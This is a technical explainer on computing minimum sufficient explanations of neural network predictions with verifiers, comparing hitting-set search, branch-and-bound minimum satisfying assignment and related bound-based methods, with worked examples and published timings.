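A search that takes fewer rounds is not always faster. On the benchmark with unequal weights, the best 2016 solver averaged 69 rounds and its predecessor averaged 229, yet they solved similar numbers of problems. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that each call to their hitting-set solver was harder, partly because it lacked the usual techniques for handling weights.

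### Starting with some sets on the list

To avoid starting with an empty list, the search can first run the one-feature checks described earlier. Each set they find excludes half of all possible candidates.

In the "lord of the rings" review, each of the ten words was a disagreement set by itself. Ten checks at the start would find all ten sets, so the first candidate would be the whole review. Without those checks, if every counterexample changed all the free words, the search could fail 1,023 times, once for every set that leaves out at least one word.

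If no single feature can flip the prediction, these checks only prove that no one-feature sets exist. Searching the pairs next takes a lot of computation. Twenty features form 190 pairs, but 784 pixels form 306,936.

A more selective approach collects only a limited number of the smallest sets. In 2016, Ignatiev and colleagues started with 100 such sets, which a MaxSAT solver found in order of size. Combined with the partial reduction described above, this solved three more problems with equal weights and 11 more with unequal weights. These gains are small compared with those from redesigning the solver.

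Other optimisation problems sometimes contain constraints that the search can use from the start. The solver that Ihalainen and colleagues describe begins by copying every constraint that mentions only variables in the objective. A neural network has no such constraints, so the search must get its first sets from checks or attacks unless it has already sampled inputs with different predictions.

### Adding several sets per round

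The search can also look for more counterexamples before it returns to the hitting-set solver. After a candidate fails, it also temporarily fixes the features in the new disagreement set and runs the verifier again. Any further counterexample must change other features, so its disagreement set shares no features with the previous one. The search repeats this until the verifier finds no counterexample.

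In the four-feature model, suppose the empty candidate fails with {a, d}. With a and d fixed, the verifier finds {b, c}. With all four fixed, nothing can change and the round ends. The two sets share no features, so the next candidate must contain at least two features, and the search skips the one-feature candidates. If the first set had been {a, b}, the round would have ended after one set, because a and b are sufficient.

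Ihalainen and colleagues' solver can also add several constraints in a round. This reduces the number of calls to the hitting-set solver but requires more checks, some of which may find sets that the search would never have needed. It works well in MaxSAT, where a single check is often quick. For a large neural network, one check can take minutes while the hitting-set problem is still small, so the gain is less certain.

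### Postponing the exact hitting set

Finding a minimum hitting set is wasted effort if the list is still too short to produce a sufficient candidate. *Postponing Optimization to Speed Up MAXSAT Solving* identifies the many calls to the integer-programming solver as the cause of a time bottleneck. It replaces optimal hitting sets with non-optimal ones where possible.

The search can use any hitting set to find a new counterexample, because each failure still adds a new set to the list. Adding one feature from the new set to the old candidate is a simple way to get the next candidate in almost no time.

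However, passing a check no longer proves that the candidate is minimum. For example, suppose the verifier rejects the empty candidate and returns {a, b}, so the search adds a. The verifier rejects {a} and returns {b, c}, so the search adds b, and {a, b} passes. The search stores {a, b} as its best explanation and calls the exact solver. The solver finds that {b} hits both sets on the list, so a one-feature explanation is still possible. The verifier then rejects {b} and returns {a, d}. The solver now finds that every hitting set has at least two features. The stored explanation has two, so it is minimum and the search ends.

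This run takes four checks, as in the original, but computes only two exact hitting sets. It ends without another check because the stored explanation has already passed. Bacchus's presentation adds that the search must not keep returning to a candidate that has passed, and that it must compute an exact hitting set from time to time, or it might never finish.

A fast, inexact solver can return hitting sets that are larger than necessary, so the verifier spends time checking candidates that an exact solver would not have returned. Like using several sets per round, this method saves time when the exact solver is the slow part of the search.

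### Attacks that change only a few words

The remedies so far get their counterexamples from the verifier. An adversarial attack can find them without it, by using the network's gradients to look for a small change that flips the prediction. Running the network once on the changed input confirms a counterexample, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists.

In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues reported that plain hitting-set search "often struggles to converge" on their sentiment classifiers, especially when the perturbation set was large. In one set of experiments, the search took about a minute when each word vector could move by 0.01 and about an hour when it could move by 0.1, but the reported spread was nearly as large as the times themselves.

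They therefore added an attack that looks for *sparse* counterexamples, which change as few words as possible. It starts with a chosen number of words to change and generates a batch of random attempts. Each attempt picks that many words and moves their vectors in the direction the gradient indicates, keeping them inside the perturbation set. If at least one attempt flips the prediction, the attack keeps the most effective one and tries again with one word fewer. Otherwise it makes new random attempts. It stops when it cannot reduce the number of words any further or has used up its budget.

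The search adds a large batch of these sparse sets in each round. La Malfa and colleagues give examples of texts for which the search found an explanation within a two-hour limit only when it used the attacks. The networks were small, and the examples are evidence that attacks can help a stalled search finish, but they don't measure the average time saved.

In the published procedure, the verifier still checks every candidate first, and the attack runs only if that check fails. The attacks save time by reducing the number of rounds. Running the attack first, and the verifier only if the attack finds nothing, would also avoid many verifier calls in the early rounds, when most candidates fail. The last candidate always needs the verifier, because failed attacks can't prove that a set is sufficient.

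Most of the work in an attack is computing gradients and choosing the batch size and budget. An attack also wastes its whole budget whenever no counterexample exists. Sparse attacks are probably the best remedy to try first for neural networks, because they take little compute compared with verification and address both the number of calls and the size of the sets.

### Back to ten out of twenty

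None of these remedies removes the exponential number of rounds in the k-of-n model with equal costs, though some of them help a little:

| Remedy | Effect when the model requires 10 of 20 features |
| --- | --- |
| Shrinking counterexamples | cuts the worst case from 431,910 failures to 167,960, but no further |
| Recording only changed features | no gain on nine-feature candidates, since all 11 free features have to change |
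| Starting with one-feature sets | finds none, because every disagreement set has at least 11 features |
| Several sets per round | a nine-feature candidate still yields only one |
| Cheap hitting sets | can reach a ten-feature explanation on the 11th check, but the proof still needs all 167,960 sets |
| Sparse attacks | can replace verifier calls, but have to find just as many counterexamples |

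Unequal costs can greatly reduce the number of candidates that fail. Suppose the 20 features have costs that double each time, starting 1, 2, 4, 8. The ten lowest-cost features together cost 1,023, and each of the others costs at least 1,024. The solver therefore never proposes any of the other ten, and at most 1,023 candidates can fail.

If each counterexample starts with every free feature at 0 and the search restores the lowest-weight ones first, only ten candidates fail. Each disagreement set then contains all ten high-weight features and one low-weight feature, so each failure adds another low-weight feature to the candidate. Doubling weights are an extreme case, but they fit Bacchus's observation that hitting-set solvers are usually more effective on problems with many different weights, while rival methods tend to do better when all weights are equal.

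With equal costs, the natural solution would be a counting rule. The single rule "keep at least ten features" could replace all 167,960 disagreement sets. Developers of MaxSAT solvers have added such rules to the loop. In MaxSAT, a logic solver can prove one in a single call by showing that no assignment leaves fewer than ten clauses unsatisfied. Proving the rule for explanations is much harder because it requires showing that every set of nine features has a counterexample, which is the same two-level question that makes the original problem hard.

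The search can take a shortcut if the features are interchangeable, meaning that they have equal values in the input and that swapping any two of them never changes the prediction or takes an input out of the perturbation set. One counterexample that changes 11 of the 20 features then proves that changing any other group of 11 can also flip the prediction. An explanation has to keep at least ten features to hit all of those groups, so the search can add the counting rule after a single counterexample. Few trained networks are exactly symmetric in this way, and near-symmetry is not enough for a proof.

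## What an unfinished search still proves

A search that needs 167,960 disagreement sets may well run out of time before it finds them all. It then leaves a list of the disagreement sets found so far and a candidate that is not an explanation, because it failed its last check.

If the search stops early, the cost of the list's minimum hitting set is still a *lower bound* on the cost of the minimum explanation, because every sufficient explanation has at least that cost.

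An *upper bound* is the size of any explanation that the verifier has proved sufficient. The whole input always provides one, and deleting features one at a time usually lowers it. In *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues look for the smallest contradictory part of a logical formula, and their search gets an upper bound from every round. Explanation search can do the same when it collects several disagreement sets per round. Once the verifier finds no more counterexamples, the features fixed so far form a sufficient explanation, though often larger than necessary.

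In the equal-cost run on the four-feature model, the first two counterexamples were {a, b} and {b, c}. Feature b hits both, so the lower bound is 1. Suppose deletion has meanwhile found the explanation {b, c, d}. The minimum explanation has between one and three features, so the gap is 2, and {b, c, d} is at most three times as large as necessary. If deletion had found {a, b} instead, the gap would be 1. The third counterexample, {a, d}, raises the lower bound to 2. If {a, b} is already known, the lower and upper bounds are equal, so the search can stop without a fourth check.

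The lower bound requires that every set on the list come from a real counterexample, not a timeout, and that the hitting set be a proven minimum. For example, {a, c} hits both {a, b} and {b, c}, but its size is not a lower bound because {b} alone hits both. The solver that Ihalainen and colleagues describe therefore raises its lower bound only when it has solved the hitting-set problem to optimality or found that no hitting set has a lower objective value than the best known solution. If the hitting-set solver runs out of time, the optimum of the problem's linear relaxation is still a valid lower bound.

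### Working on both bounds at once

A search can also concentrate on the upper bound. In each round, the solver looks for any hitting set smaller than the best explanation so far, rather than a minimum one. If that set passes the check, it becomes the new best explanation. Otherwise, the search adds to the list of sets that must be hit. When no smaller hitting set exists, the best explanation is a minimum. Each round is quicker, but the search has no useful lower bound until its last step, so a user who interrupts it does not learn how far the result may be from the minimum.

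*Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving* compares the two approaches on general optimisation problems and runs them in parallel with a shared list and shared bounds. On one satellite-scheduling problem, no version finished within 30 minutes. The search with minimum hitting sets placed the optimal cost between 234 and 271. The other search found a solution with cost 264, but no lower bound. Running together, they placed the optimal cost between 245 and 263. Each check in these problems is a call to a fast logic solver, so the gain may be smaller for neural networks, where the checks take most of the time.

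### One-feature sets, pairs and vertex cover

In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) designed a method for neural networks that aims for a small gap between the upper and lower bounds without requiring the exact minimum. One process lowers the upper bound while another raises the lower bound.

The first process frees features one at a time, starting with those the LIME tool rates least important. It frees a feature only after the verifier has proved that the features still fixed are enough to guarantee the prediction. The fixed features therefore form a sufficient explanation at every moment, even if the process never finishes.

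The second process looks for small disagreement sets:

1. For each feature, free it alone and call the verifier. A counterexample gives a one-feature set.
2. For each pair of the remaining features, free both and call the verifier. A counterexample gives a two-feature set.
3. Find the smallest set of features that hits every pair from step 2.
4. Add its size to the number of one-feature sets. The total is the lower bound.

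The addition in step 4 is safe because the pairs contain only features that are not one-feature sets, so no feature counts twice.

Step 3 is the *minimum vertex cover* problem. Each feature is a dot, and a line joins the two features of each pair. The goal is to choose as few dots as possible so that every line has a chosen dot on at least one end. This is still NP-hard, but Bassan and Katz report that MaxSAT and integer-programming solvers often solve it quickly.

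The four-feature model has no one-feature sets, and its pairs give the lines a–b, a–c, a–d and b–c. No single dot touches all four lines, but a and b together do, so the lower bound is 2, which is exact. With the threshold at 6, a is a one-feature set and the pairs form a triangle between b, c and d. Touching all three sides of the triangle takes two dots, and a must be included as well, so the lower bound is 3, which is also exact.

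The processes share their results. If the first process has freed a in the original model, the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} show that b, c and d must all stay, without further checks. Bassan and Katz use a similar shortcut after a failed deletion. They keep the freed features at the values they had in the counterexample and test whether changing one more feature also flips the prediction. If it does, that feature must stay.

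### What the ratio guarantees

Suppose the method stops with an explanation of seven features and a lower bound of five. The explanation is then at most 7/5 times as large as the minimum. This *approximation ratio* is guaranteed only for that input, and it isn't known until the search stops. The method can also fail to produce a ratio. In the model that requires 10 of 20 features, the smallest disagreement sets have 11 features, so none of the 210 checks of single features and pairs finds one. The lower bound therefore stays at zero and can't be used to compute a ratio.

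The lower bound also depends on how the vertex cover problem is solved. For large inputs, Bassan and Katz suggest a fast greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks a line with neither dot chosen and takes both dots. This cover has at most twice the minimum size, so only half its size is a safe lower bound. In the four-feature model, the algorithm might pick a–d and then b–c, which takes all four features. Half of that is 2, the correct bound. Using 4 would wrongly imply that every explanation needs at least four features, when {a, b} is an explanation with two.

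Bassan and Katz used the greedy algorithm in their experiments and do not mention halving the result. If they counted the whole cover, the ratios below are somewhat too good. The error may be limited, because the lower bound rose most steeply while the search was finding one-feature sets, which the greedy step does not affect.

Larger disagreement sets can improve the bound, but an image with 784 pixels has about 80 million groups of three to check. A formula in the paper's appendix adds the bounds for different set sizes, and the result can be too high. If the sets are {a, b} and {a, c, d}, each needs one feature, but feature a hits both, so the correct bound is 1, while adding gives 2. Solving a single hitting-set problem over all the sets avoids this error.

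### Bundles of features

Bassan and Katz also group the features into *bundles*, such as patches of neighbouring pixels, and keep or free each bundle as a whole. The pixels in a sufficient set of bundles form a sufficient explanation in the ordinary sense. There are far fewer bundles than pixels, so the search needs fewer checks. Bassan and Katz also argue that people find a few patches easier to read than scattered pixels.

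A bundle may, however, include features that the explanation doesn't need. Suppose the bundles in the four-feature model are {a, d} and {b, c}. Changing either bundle can flip the prediction, so both must stay, and the smallest explanation made of whole bundles has all four features. In terms of single features, the two bundles prove only that an explanation needs at least one feature from each. The lower bound is therefore 2, so the explanation could be up to twice as large as necessary. In this model it is, because two features are enough.

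The 2022 experiments used two small networks, each with 40 hidden neurons, that classify images of handwritten digits and of clothing. Bassan and Katz used the Marabou verifier to explain the predictions for the 100 images in each data set on which the network was least confident, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Images and features | Finished within an hour | Average time in seconds | Ratio to the minimum explanation | Ratio to the minimum bundle explanation |
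| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 | 1.61 | – |
| Digits, bundles | 100% | 115.3 | 5.13 | 1.49 |
| Clothing, pixels | 100% | 140.8 | 1.23 | – |
| Clothing, bundles | 100% | 119.6 | 1.62 | 1.15 |

The ratios are averages of the proven upper limits, so the explanations may be closer to the minimum size than these figures show. (The paper's main text gives 1.19 instead of 1.23 for clothing.) In the first row, the method ran out of time on 84% of the digit images, but it still proved that its explanations were, on average, at most 1.61 times the minimum size. Bundles made the search on digits about 28 times faster, but left a much wider gap to the minimum pixel explanation.

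The choice of images probably helped keep the gap small. When a network is barely confident, a single pixel is more likely to flip its prediction, which produces more one-feature sets and a higher lower bound. The gap could be much larger on confident predictions.

### Circuits inside a network

In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues applied the duality to a network's internal parts instead of its inputs. A *circuit* is a set of these parts, such as neurons or the filters of an image network, that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself. Researchers look for circuits to learn how a network produces its outputs.

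Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the outputs of all other parts of the network with fixed values, such as zero, and comparing the result with the full network on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *faithful* if it meets a chosen standard. Their own standard requires a verifier to prove that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a neighbourhood. Circuits that had passed only the sampled test met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network.

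A *blocking set* is a group of parts that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. It corresponds to a disagreement set, with parts in place of features and faithful circuits in place of sufficient explanations. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set of all the blocking sets.

The algorithm tries possible blocking sets in order of size:

1. Start with an empty list and groups of one part.
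2. Remove each group of the current size from the full network, skipping any group that contains one already on the list. If the remaining network is not faithful, add the group to the list.
3. Compute a minimum hitting set of the list and check whether it is a faithful circuit.
4. If it is, return it as the smallest. Otherwise, increase the group size by one and repeat, up to a chosen limit.

If the algorithm reaches the limit, the size of its last hitting set is still a lower bound on every faithful circuit.

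On the four-feature model, the same procedure would take 12 checks. Checking the four single features finds no disagreement sets, so the first hitting set is empty and fails its check. Checking the six pairs then finds the four minimal disagreement sets, and the next hitting set, {a, b} or {a, c}, passes its check.

### Why the faithfulness test must be monotone

Step 2 removes a group only from the full network. If the result is unfaithful, the method counts every smaller circuit without that group as unfaithful too. This is justified only if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

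An example that Hadad and colleagues use for deletion shows how the lower bound can be wrong. A network takes a number x between 0 and 1. Three neurons each output x, and the network computes the first minus the second plus the third, which is x. Removing a neuron sets its output to 0. Removing only the first or only the third neuron makes the result 0, and removing only the second makes it 2x. Each neuron therefore looks like a blocking set, so the hitting set contains all three. The algorithm would report a lower bound of 3, but the smallest faithful circuit has one neuron, because the third neuron alone also gives x.

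To avoid this, Hadad and colleagues let the removed parts take varying values instead of zero. A circuit has to stay faithful when the other parts take any outputs they could produce for inputs in a second neighbourhood. The test is monotone if the second neighbourhood contains the first and any mixture of outputs from different inputs is also possible. Any value a part takes inside the circuit is then one it could also take outside, so adding a part to the circuit only removes cases from the check.

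The experiments met the first condition, with neighbourhoods of radius 0.01 and 0.012. The second condition is harder to meet, because neurons that share an input usually can't take arbitrary combinations of values, and each check took all its replacement values from a single input. The theorem therefore may not strictly cover these runs.

### Blocking sets of at most three parts

Hadad and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network for handwritten digits with 34 neurons, counting the ten outputs. They used 50 images and stopped at groups of three, which still allows up to 6,579 groups per image. Most runs needed thousands of verifier calls, each limited to 30 seconds. Checks on groups of the same size are independent, so 14 processes could share them, and the speed grew almost in proportion to the number of processes.

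No circuit from the other methods was smaller than the hitting set for its image, so the lower bound held throughout. In some runs, one-at-a-time deletion had found a circuit of exactly that size, which must therefore be as small as possible. Some hitting sets also passed the faithfulness check. These results exclude one image, for which the test accepted an empty circuit.

The hitting-set method was the slowest of the three methods compared. Binary search was the fastest, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one indispensable part. Deletion took longer than binary search but found smaller circuits, so it is probably the better choice for someone who only wants a small circuit. Only the hitting-set method can show how much smaller a circuit could be.

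### Trying sets by size or waiting for counterexamples

The loop of Ignatiev and colleagues lets the failed candidates determine which disagreement sets it finds, so no failed check is wasted. But a round can't start until the previous one ends, and the sets may be large. Trying groups in order of size finds all the small disagreement sets, and the work can be split across many processors, but this also means checking every small group that turns out not to matter.

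For the model that requires 10 of 20 features, trying every group by size takes 616,665 checks before the first disagreement set appears, and the lower bound is zero until then. The loop gets a lower bound of 1 from its first counterexample. Its last stage only rules out the remaining nine-feature candidates, so a user who accepts an explanation that may be one feature larger than the smallest can stop before that stage.

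Trying sets by size can also suit a limited verifier better. Checks on small groups leave almost all of the input fixed, so the verifier can often finish them even on a network where it could never prove a small explanation sufficient. These checks can therefore provide a lower bound where the loop's later checks would time out.

For most inputs, the one-feature checks are a sensible place to start, since there is only one per feature. If they find many sets, checking the pairs is probably worthwhile too, especially if processors are idle. If they find few or none, the loop is the better choice.

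## Minimum satisfying assignment: searching for what can be left free

Hitting-set search builds an explanation by finding which features it must keep. One can instead look for sets of features that can all vary at once without changing the prediction, and choose the set with the greatest total weight. The remaining features form a minimum explanation.

The best-known algorithm of this kind comes from software verification, where the problem it solves is called *minimum satisfying assignment* (MSA). La Malfa and colleagues also call the algorithm "MSA" and the hitting-set algorithm "HS", which is confusing because both compute a minimum satisfying assignment. The MSA algorithm looks for features to free using a form of branch and bound, which verifiers also use within a single check, but it branches on features instead of neurons.

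### An assignment whose values come from the input

A satisfying assignment gives every variable in a formula a value so that the formula is true. A minimum satisfying assignment gives values to only some of the variables, chosen to have the lowest total weight that still makes the formula true whatever values the others take. *Minimum Satisfying Assignments for SMT* (Dillig, Dillig and colleagues, 2012) presented the first algorithm for finding one when the formula contains arithmetic.

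One of their examples, with the variables renamed, is a formula about four whole numbers:

p + q + r > 0 or p + q + r + s < 5

Setting s to 0 is enough to make the formula true. If p + q + r is positive, the first part holds. Otherwise p + q + r is at most 0, so p + q + r + s is below 5 and the second part holds. When all variables have equal weight, this is a minimum satisfying assignment.

An explanation has less freedom than a satisfying assignment because it can only fix features at their input values. Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when the formula is true, and the input has p, q and r at −1 and s at 5. The sum of all four is 2, so the prediction is "yes". Raising s to 8 changes it to "no", and so does raising p, q or r alone to 2. Each feature is therefore a disagreement set by itself, and the minimum explanation is the entire input, even though the formula has a satisfying assignment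 that fixes only one variable.

La Malfa and colleagues apply the idea to the formula "if the input lies in the perturbation set, the network makes the original prediction". They show that a minimum explanation is a minimum satisfying assignment of this formula, with the values restricted to those in the input. Without this restriction, setting a single word to a vector outside the perturbation set would make the "if" part false and the whole formula true, whatever the network predicts.

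Taking the kept variables' values from the input also makes the checks easier. In the general problem, a check has to determine whether *some* values of the kept variables make the formula true for *all* values of the others. Dillig and colleagues do this with quantifier elimination, which rewrites the formula without the "for all". With the kept values already fixed, the check doesn't have to search for them, so an ordinary verifier call is enough.

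### The maximum universal subset

Dillig and colleagues call a set of variables *universal* if the formula can be true for all of their values at once. For a classifier, this means a set of features that can all be left free together, so its complement is a sufficient explanation. A *maximum universal subset* is a universal set with the highest total cost, and its complement is a minimum explanation because

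cost of the explanation = cost of all features − cost of the free features

and the cost of all features is fixed.

In the four-feature model with threshold 5, the free features may lower the score by at most 3 in total. The universal sets are therefore the empty set, the four single features, {b, d} and {c, d}. With equal costs, {b, d} and {c, d} are the largest, and they leave the explanations {a, c} and {a, b} respectively. If a costs 5 and the others cost 1 each, the universal set with the highest cost is {a}. It leaves the explanation {b, c, d}, which costs 3, the total cost of 8 minus 5.

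Every subset of a universal set is also universal. So once a check shows that a and d can't both be free, the search can skip every larger set that contains both.

### Branch and bound, step by step

The algorithm tracks the features it has freed, the candidates it might still free, and the best result so far. It starts with no features freed and every feature a candidate.

1. If freeing all the remaining candidates would not beat the best result, abandon this branch.
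2. Otherwise, choose a candidate.
3. Run the verifier with this feature free as well.
4. If the check passes, test each remaining candidate individually together with the free features, and drop those that fail.
5. Go through the same steps with the chosen feature free and the remaining candidates. If this gives a better result, record it.
6. Whether or not the check in step 3 passed, go through the same steps with the chosen feature kept.

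La Malfa and colleagues added step 4, which they call "shrink". The other steps are from the 2012 algorithm. If the check in step 3 fails, the search skips steps 4 and 5, so it has only one branch to explore.

Here is the run on the four-feature model with equal costs, choosing features in the order a, b, c, d:

| Check | Features left free | Lowest score | Result | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
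| 1 | a | 5 | passes | a can be free |
| 2 | a, b | 3 | fails | drop b |
| 3 | a, c | 3 | fails | drop c |
| 4 | a, d | 4 | fails | drop d, record {b, c, d} as the best explanation |
| 5 | b | 6 | passes | with a kept, b can be free |
| 6 | b, c | 4 | fails | drop c |
| 7 | b, d | 5 | passes | d remains a candidate |
| 8 | b, d | 5 | passes | record {a, c} as the best explanation |

In the last branch, the search keeps both a and b. Only c and d could then be free, which would at best equal the two free features already found. The search abandons the branch without a check and returns {a, c}, so it does not find the other minimum explanation, {a, b}.

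The eighth check repeats the seventh because step 4 tests d and step 3 then tests it again. A program that stores its results would need seven checks, and so would the 2012 version, which has no step 4. Dropping candidates saves time on larger problems, where the search would otherwise retest the same failed feature in many deeper branches. It also leaves fewer candidates to count in step 1, so the search can abandon branches earlier.

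### Bounds from opposite directions

Branch and bound has a valid explanation throughout the search. Before the first check, it is the whole input. After check 1 in the run above, it is {b, c, d}, and by check 7 the verifier has proved {a, c} sufficient. Stopping the search early still gives an explanation that guarantees the prediction and whose cost is an upper bound on the minimum.

The search gives only a weak lower bound until it is nearly finished. After it has explored every case where feature a is free, at most b, c and d can be free in the remaining cases, so an explanation needs at least one feature. The search can't rule out a one-feature explanation until check 6 shows that b and c can't both be free.

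The search for a minimum satisfying assignment produces explanations as it runs, and their sizes are upper bounds on the smallest size, whereas plain hitting-set search gives only lower bounds until it ends. A user with two processors could run both searches and combine their bounds.

The two searches also need different kinds of answers from the verifier. Hitting-set search uses counterexamples and needs only one proof, at the end. Branch and bound needs a proof each time it frees a feature, and four of the eight checks above were proofs. When a check fails, branch and bound uses only the fact that it failed, not which features the counterexample changed. It can therefore work with a verifier that returns no counterexamples, but it gets less information than hitting-set search from one that does.

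The early proofs are easier than the last ones because few features are free at that stage. As in hitting-set search, counting a timeout as a failure keeps the result sufficient, but the result is no longer proven to be minimum.

### Small, medium and large explanations

The k-of-n model from earlier makes the number of checks easy to compare. Here it has 20 features, and every minimum explanation keeps k of them.

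For n features, branch and bound without step 4 makes C(n + 1, k) − 1 checks when all costs are equal. The number of checks in hitting-set search depends on the counterexamples. The counts in the third column below are for a search that shrinks each disagreement set as far as possible, and they exclude the extra model runs this requires. The counts in the last column are for the case where every counterexample changes all the free features.

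| Features kept, out of 20 | Branch and bound | Hitting sets, small counterexamples | Hitting sets, large counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,329 | 191 | 212 |
| 10 | 352,715 | 167,961 | 431,911 |
| 18 | 1,329 | 1,141 | 1,048,366 |
| 20 | 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Hitting-set search does best when the explanation is short, because it finds a short explanation after considering few candidates. Branch and bound does well when almost everything can be left free, because it soon finds a large free set that few other branches could beat. It also does well when almost nothing can be left free, because most checks fail and there is little to branch on.

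Hitting-set search depends heavily on small counterexamples when explanations are long, as in the real case of the "lord of the rings" review, where every word has to stay in the explanation. Branch and bound would need only ten checks for this review, one per word, even without the remedies that hitting-set search relies on.

Dillig and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 400 formulas from a program-analysis tool, with up to about 40 variables. The hardest formulas were those whose minimum satisfying assignment used around 60% of the variables. The search abandoned more branches when the assignment was smaller, because they could not beat the best result so far, and when it was larger, because a check failed. The basic algorithm became impractical beyond about 18 variables, so they added ways to choose a better variable order and starting bound.

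### Which feature to try first

The order of the features does not affect the size of the result, but it can greatly affect how long the search takes. Dillig and colleagues recommend starting with variables that are likely to be in the minimum assignment. Trying to free one of these often fails, which removes a whole branch near the top of the search. If it succeeds, both branches remain.

In the four-feature model with threshold 6, every explanation has to keep feature a, so trying to free it first fails immediately, and the whole search takes six checks. If the search tries the features in the order b, c, d, a, it tests a again with each of the other features free and takes nine checks.

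With unequal costs, La Malfa and colleagues try the highest-cost words first. Suppose a costs 5, the others cost 1 each, and the threshold is 5 again. The first check frees a, and the next three show that nothing else can be free with it. The other three features cost only 3 in total, so no combination without a can do better, and the search stops after four checks. In the order b, c, d, a, it takes 11 checks because it first explores combinations with a total cost of at most 2.

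These two rules can conflict, since the minimum explanation often leaves out high-cost features. Trying a high-cost feature first is still useful whether or not it can be left free. If it can, the search has a high best result from the start. Otherwise, the feature's cost no longer counts towards what the remaining candidates could achieve.

A good explanation known in advance lets the search abandon branches earlier. To get one, Dillig and colleagues use the logical structure of the formula. Take, again with renamed variables:

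(p + q ≥ 0 or 2r + s ≤ 10) and p − q ≤ 5

The conditions p + q ≥ 0 and p − q ≤ 5 can hold together and make the formula true, so two variables, p and q, are enough. The other pair, 2r + s ≤ 10 and p − q ≤ 5, uses all four variables. Finding the group of conditions with the fewest variables exactly took longer than the rest of the search, so Dillig and colleagues stop looking after a fixed number of steps. The resulting assignments are on average 7.7% larger than the minimum, compared with 30.6% for assignments found by removing variables one at a time.

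The other addition uses the formula to find groups of variables that can't all be free. The search backtracks without a check as soon as the free set contains such a group. A disagreement set is the same kind of group, so a branch-and-bound search for explanations could store its counterexamples and use them in the same way. On the hardest formulas, the two additions together cut the average time from 28.2 seconds to 2.7 seconds.

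The first addition probably doesn't carry over well to neural networks, since a typical neuron depends on many inputs and a group of conditions that settles the prediction would involve nearly all of them. An explanation found by deleting features one at a time is the obvious substitute, but it doesn't always save many checks. In the four-feature run, knowing {a, b} from the start would save only the repeated eighth check.

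### Memory, and what one check can pass on to the next

Branch and bound needs little memory. It stores the best result so far and its current path through the features, which is never longer than the number of features. Hitting-set search has to store its whole list of disagreement sets, which can grow exponentially with the number of features.

A verifier can also reuse results from earlier checks. Dillig and colleagues' solver did this with the contradictions it had learned, because successive formulas were so similar. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does the same for neural networks. Its verifier records combinations of on and off neurons that it has proved no counterexample can have. Such a combination stays impossible when the set of allowed inputs shrinks, so the verifier can reuse it in any later check that fixes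 at least the same features.

In hitting-set search, results from checking a rejected candidate can therefore be reused for a later candidate that contains it. Results proved for {a} also hold for {a, b}, but not necessarily for {b}. The last and hardest check can use results from every earlier candidate that is a subset of the final one. There may be little to reuse, though, because a check that quickly finds a counterexample proves few combinations impossible.

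In branch and bound, freeing another feature enlarges the set of allowed inputs, so a check's results don't carry over to deeper checks, though they can carry over to a later branch. In the eight-check run, check 2 freed a and b, so anything learned there is also valid in check 5, which frees only b.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested reusing recorded combinations on a procedure that starts with every feature fixed and frees groups of them, not on either of the two searches here. Of the 1,000 traffic-sign images in their sample, 70 had recorded combinations to reuse. For those 70, explanations averaged 844 features with reuse and 849 without, although the version with reuse tended to reach small explanations sooner. On this evidence, reuse is a small improvement and not a reason to choose one search over the other.

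### The 2021 timings on text classifiers

La Malfa and colleagues ran both searches on their sentiment classifiers. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because verifiers have improved since 2021, but they compare the two designs on the same kind of network. The radius is the distance that each word's vector could move:

| Radius | Explanation length | Branch and bound, seconds | Hitting sets, seconds | Hitting sets ÷ branch and bound |
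| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8.08 ± 7.9 | 63.70 ± 63.69 | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176.22 ± 175.92 | 339.96 ± 334.66 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 | 1.4 |

Branch and bound was faster at every radius, but its lead shrank from about eightfold to 1.4-fold as the radius grew. One possible reason is that a larger radius makes counterexamples easier to find but proofs slower, and branch and bound needs many proofs.

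The numbers after the ± signs are almost as large as the times themselves, and the paper does not define them. They may be half the range between the smallest and largest values, which would make the main figures midpoints. The lengths would then run from 0 to 10, 1 to 10 and 5 to 10 words, and the slowest hitting-set run would have taken 7,099 seconds, just under the two-hour limit the paper gives for another experiment. The ratios would mostly compare the slowest text for each method, and could be quite different for a typical text.

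The paper also does not state how many texts the table covers, which data set they came from, what the time limit was, or how texts that timed out were handled. If those texts were left out, the times at the largest radius cover only the easier cases. It is also unclear whether the hitting-set times include the time spent on the sparse attacks described earlier.

So the table can't establish that branch and bound is faster on average, or that hitting sets would overtake it at a larger radius. It is even weaker evidence about longer inputs. The maximum length of ten suggests that the texts had ten words, which allows only 1,024 possible explanations. An hour is long for so few possibilities, so the individual checks were probably slow, and a faster verifier could change the ratio as well as the times.

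### Mint: minimum satisfying assignments by hitting sets

*On Finding Minimum Satisfying Assignments* (Ignatiev, Previti and Marques-Silva, 2016) presented Mint, a solver that uses hitting-set search to compute minimum satisfying assignments of logical formulas. In the paper's comparison, Mint outperformed Mistral, the solver in which Dillig and colleagues had implemented branch and bound.

Mint picks a smallest set of variables to keep and checks whether some values for them make the formula true for all values of the rest, the free variables. If the check fails, Mint starts with the set of all free variables and uses further checks to shrink it, as long as the remaining ones still can't all be free. Mint can't get a disagreement set from a single counterexample, because for each choice of values for the kept variables, different values of the free variables may make the formula false.

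One of their examples, with renamed variables and slightly simplified, is true when u + v ≥ 0, or when w ≤ 0 and v ≤ u:

| Variables kept | Result | Set added to the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | fails | {v, w} |
| v | fails | {u} |
| u, w | passes with u = 1 and w = 0 | none |

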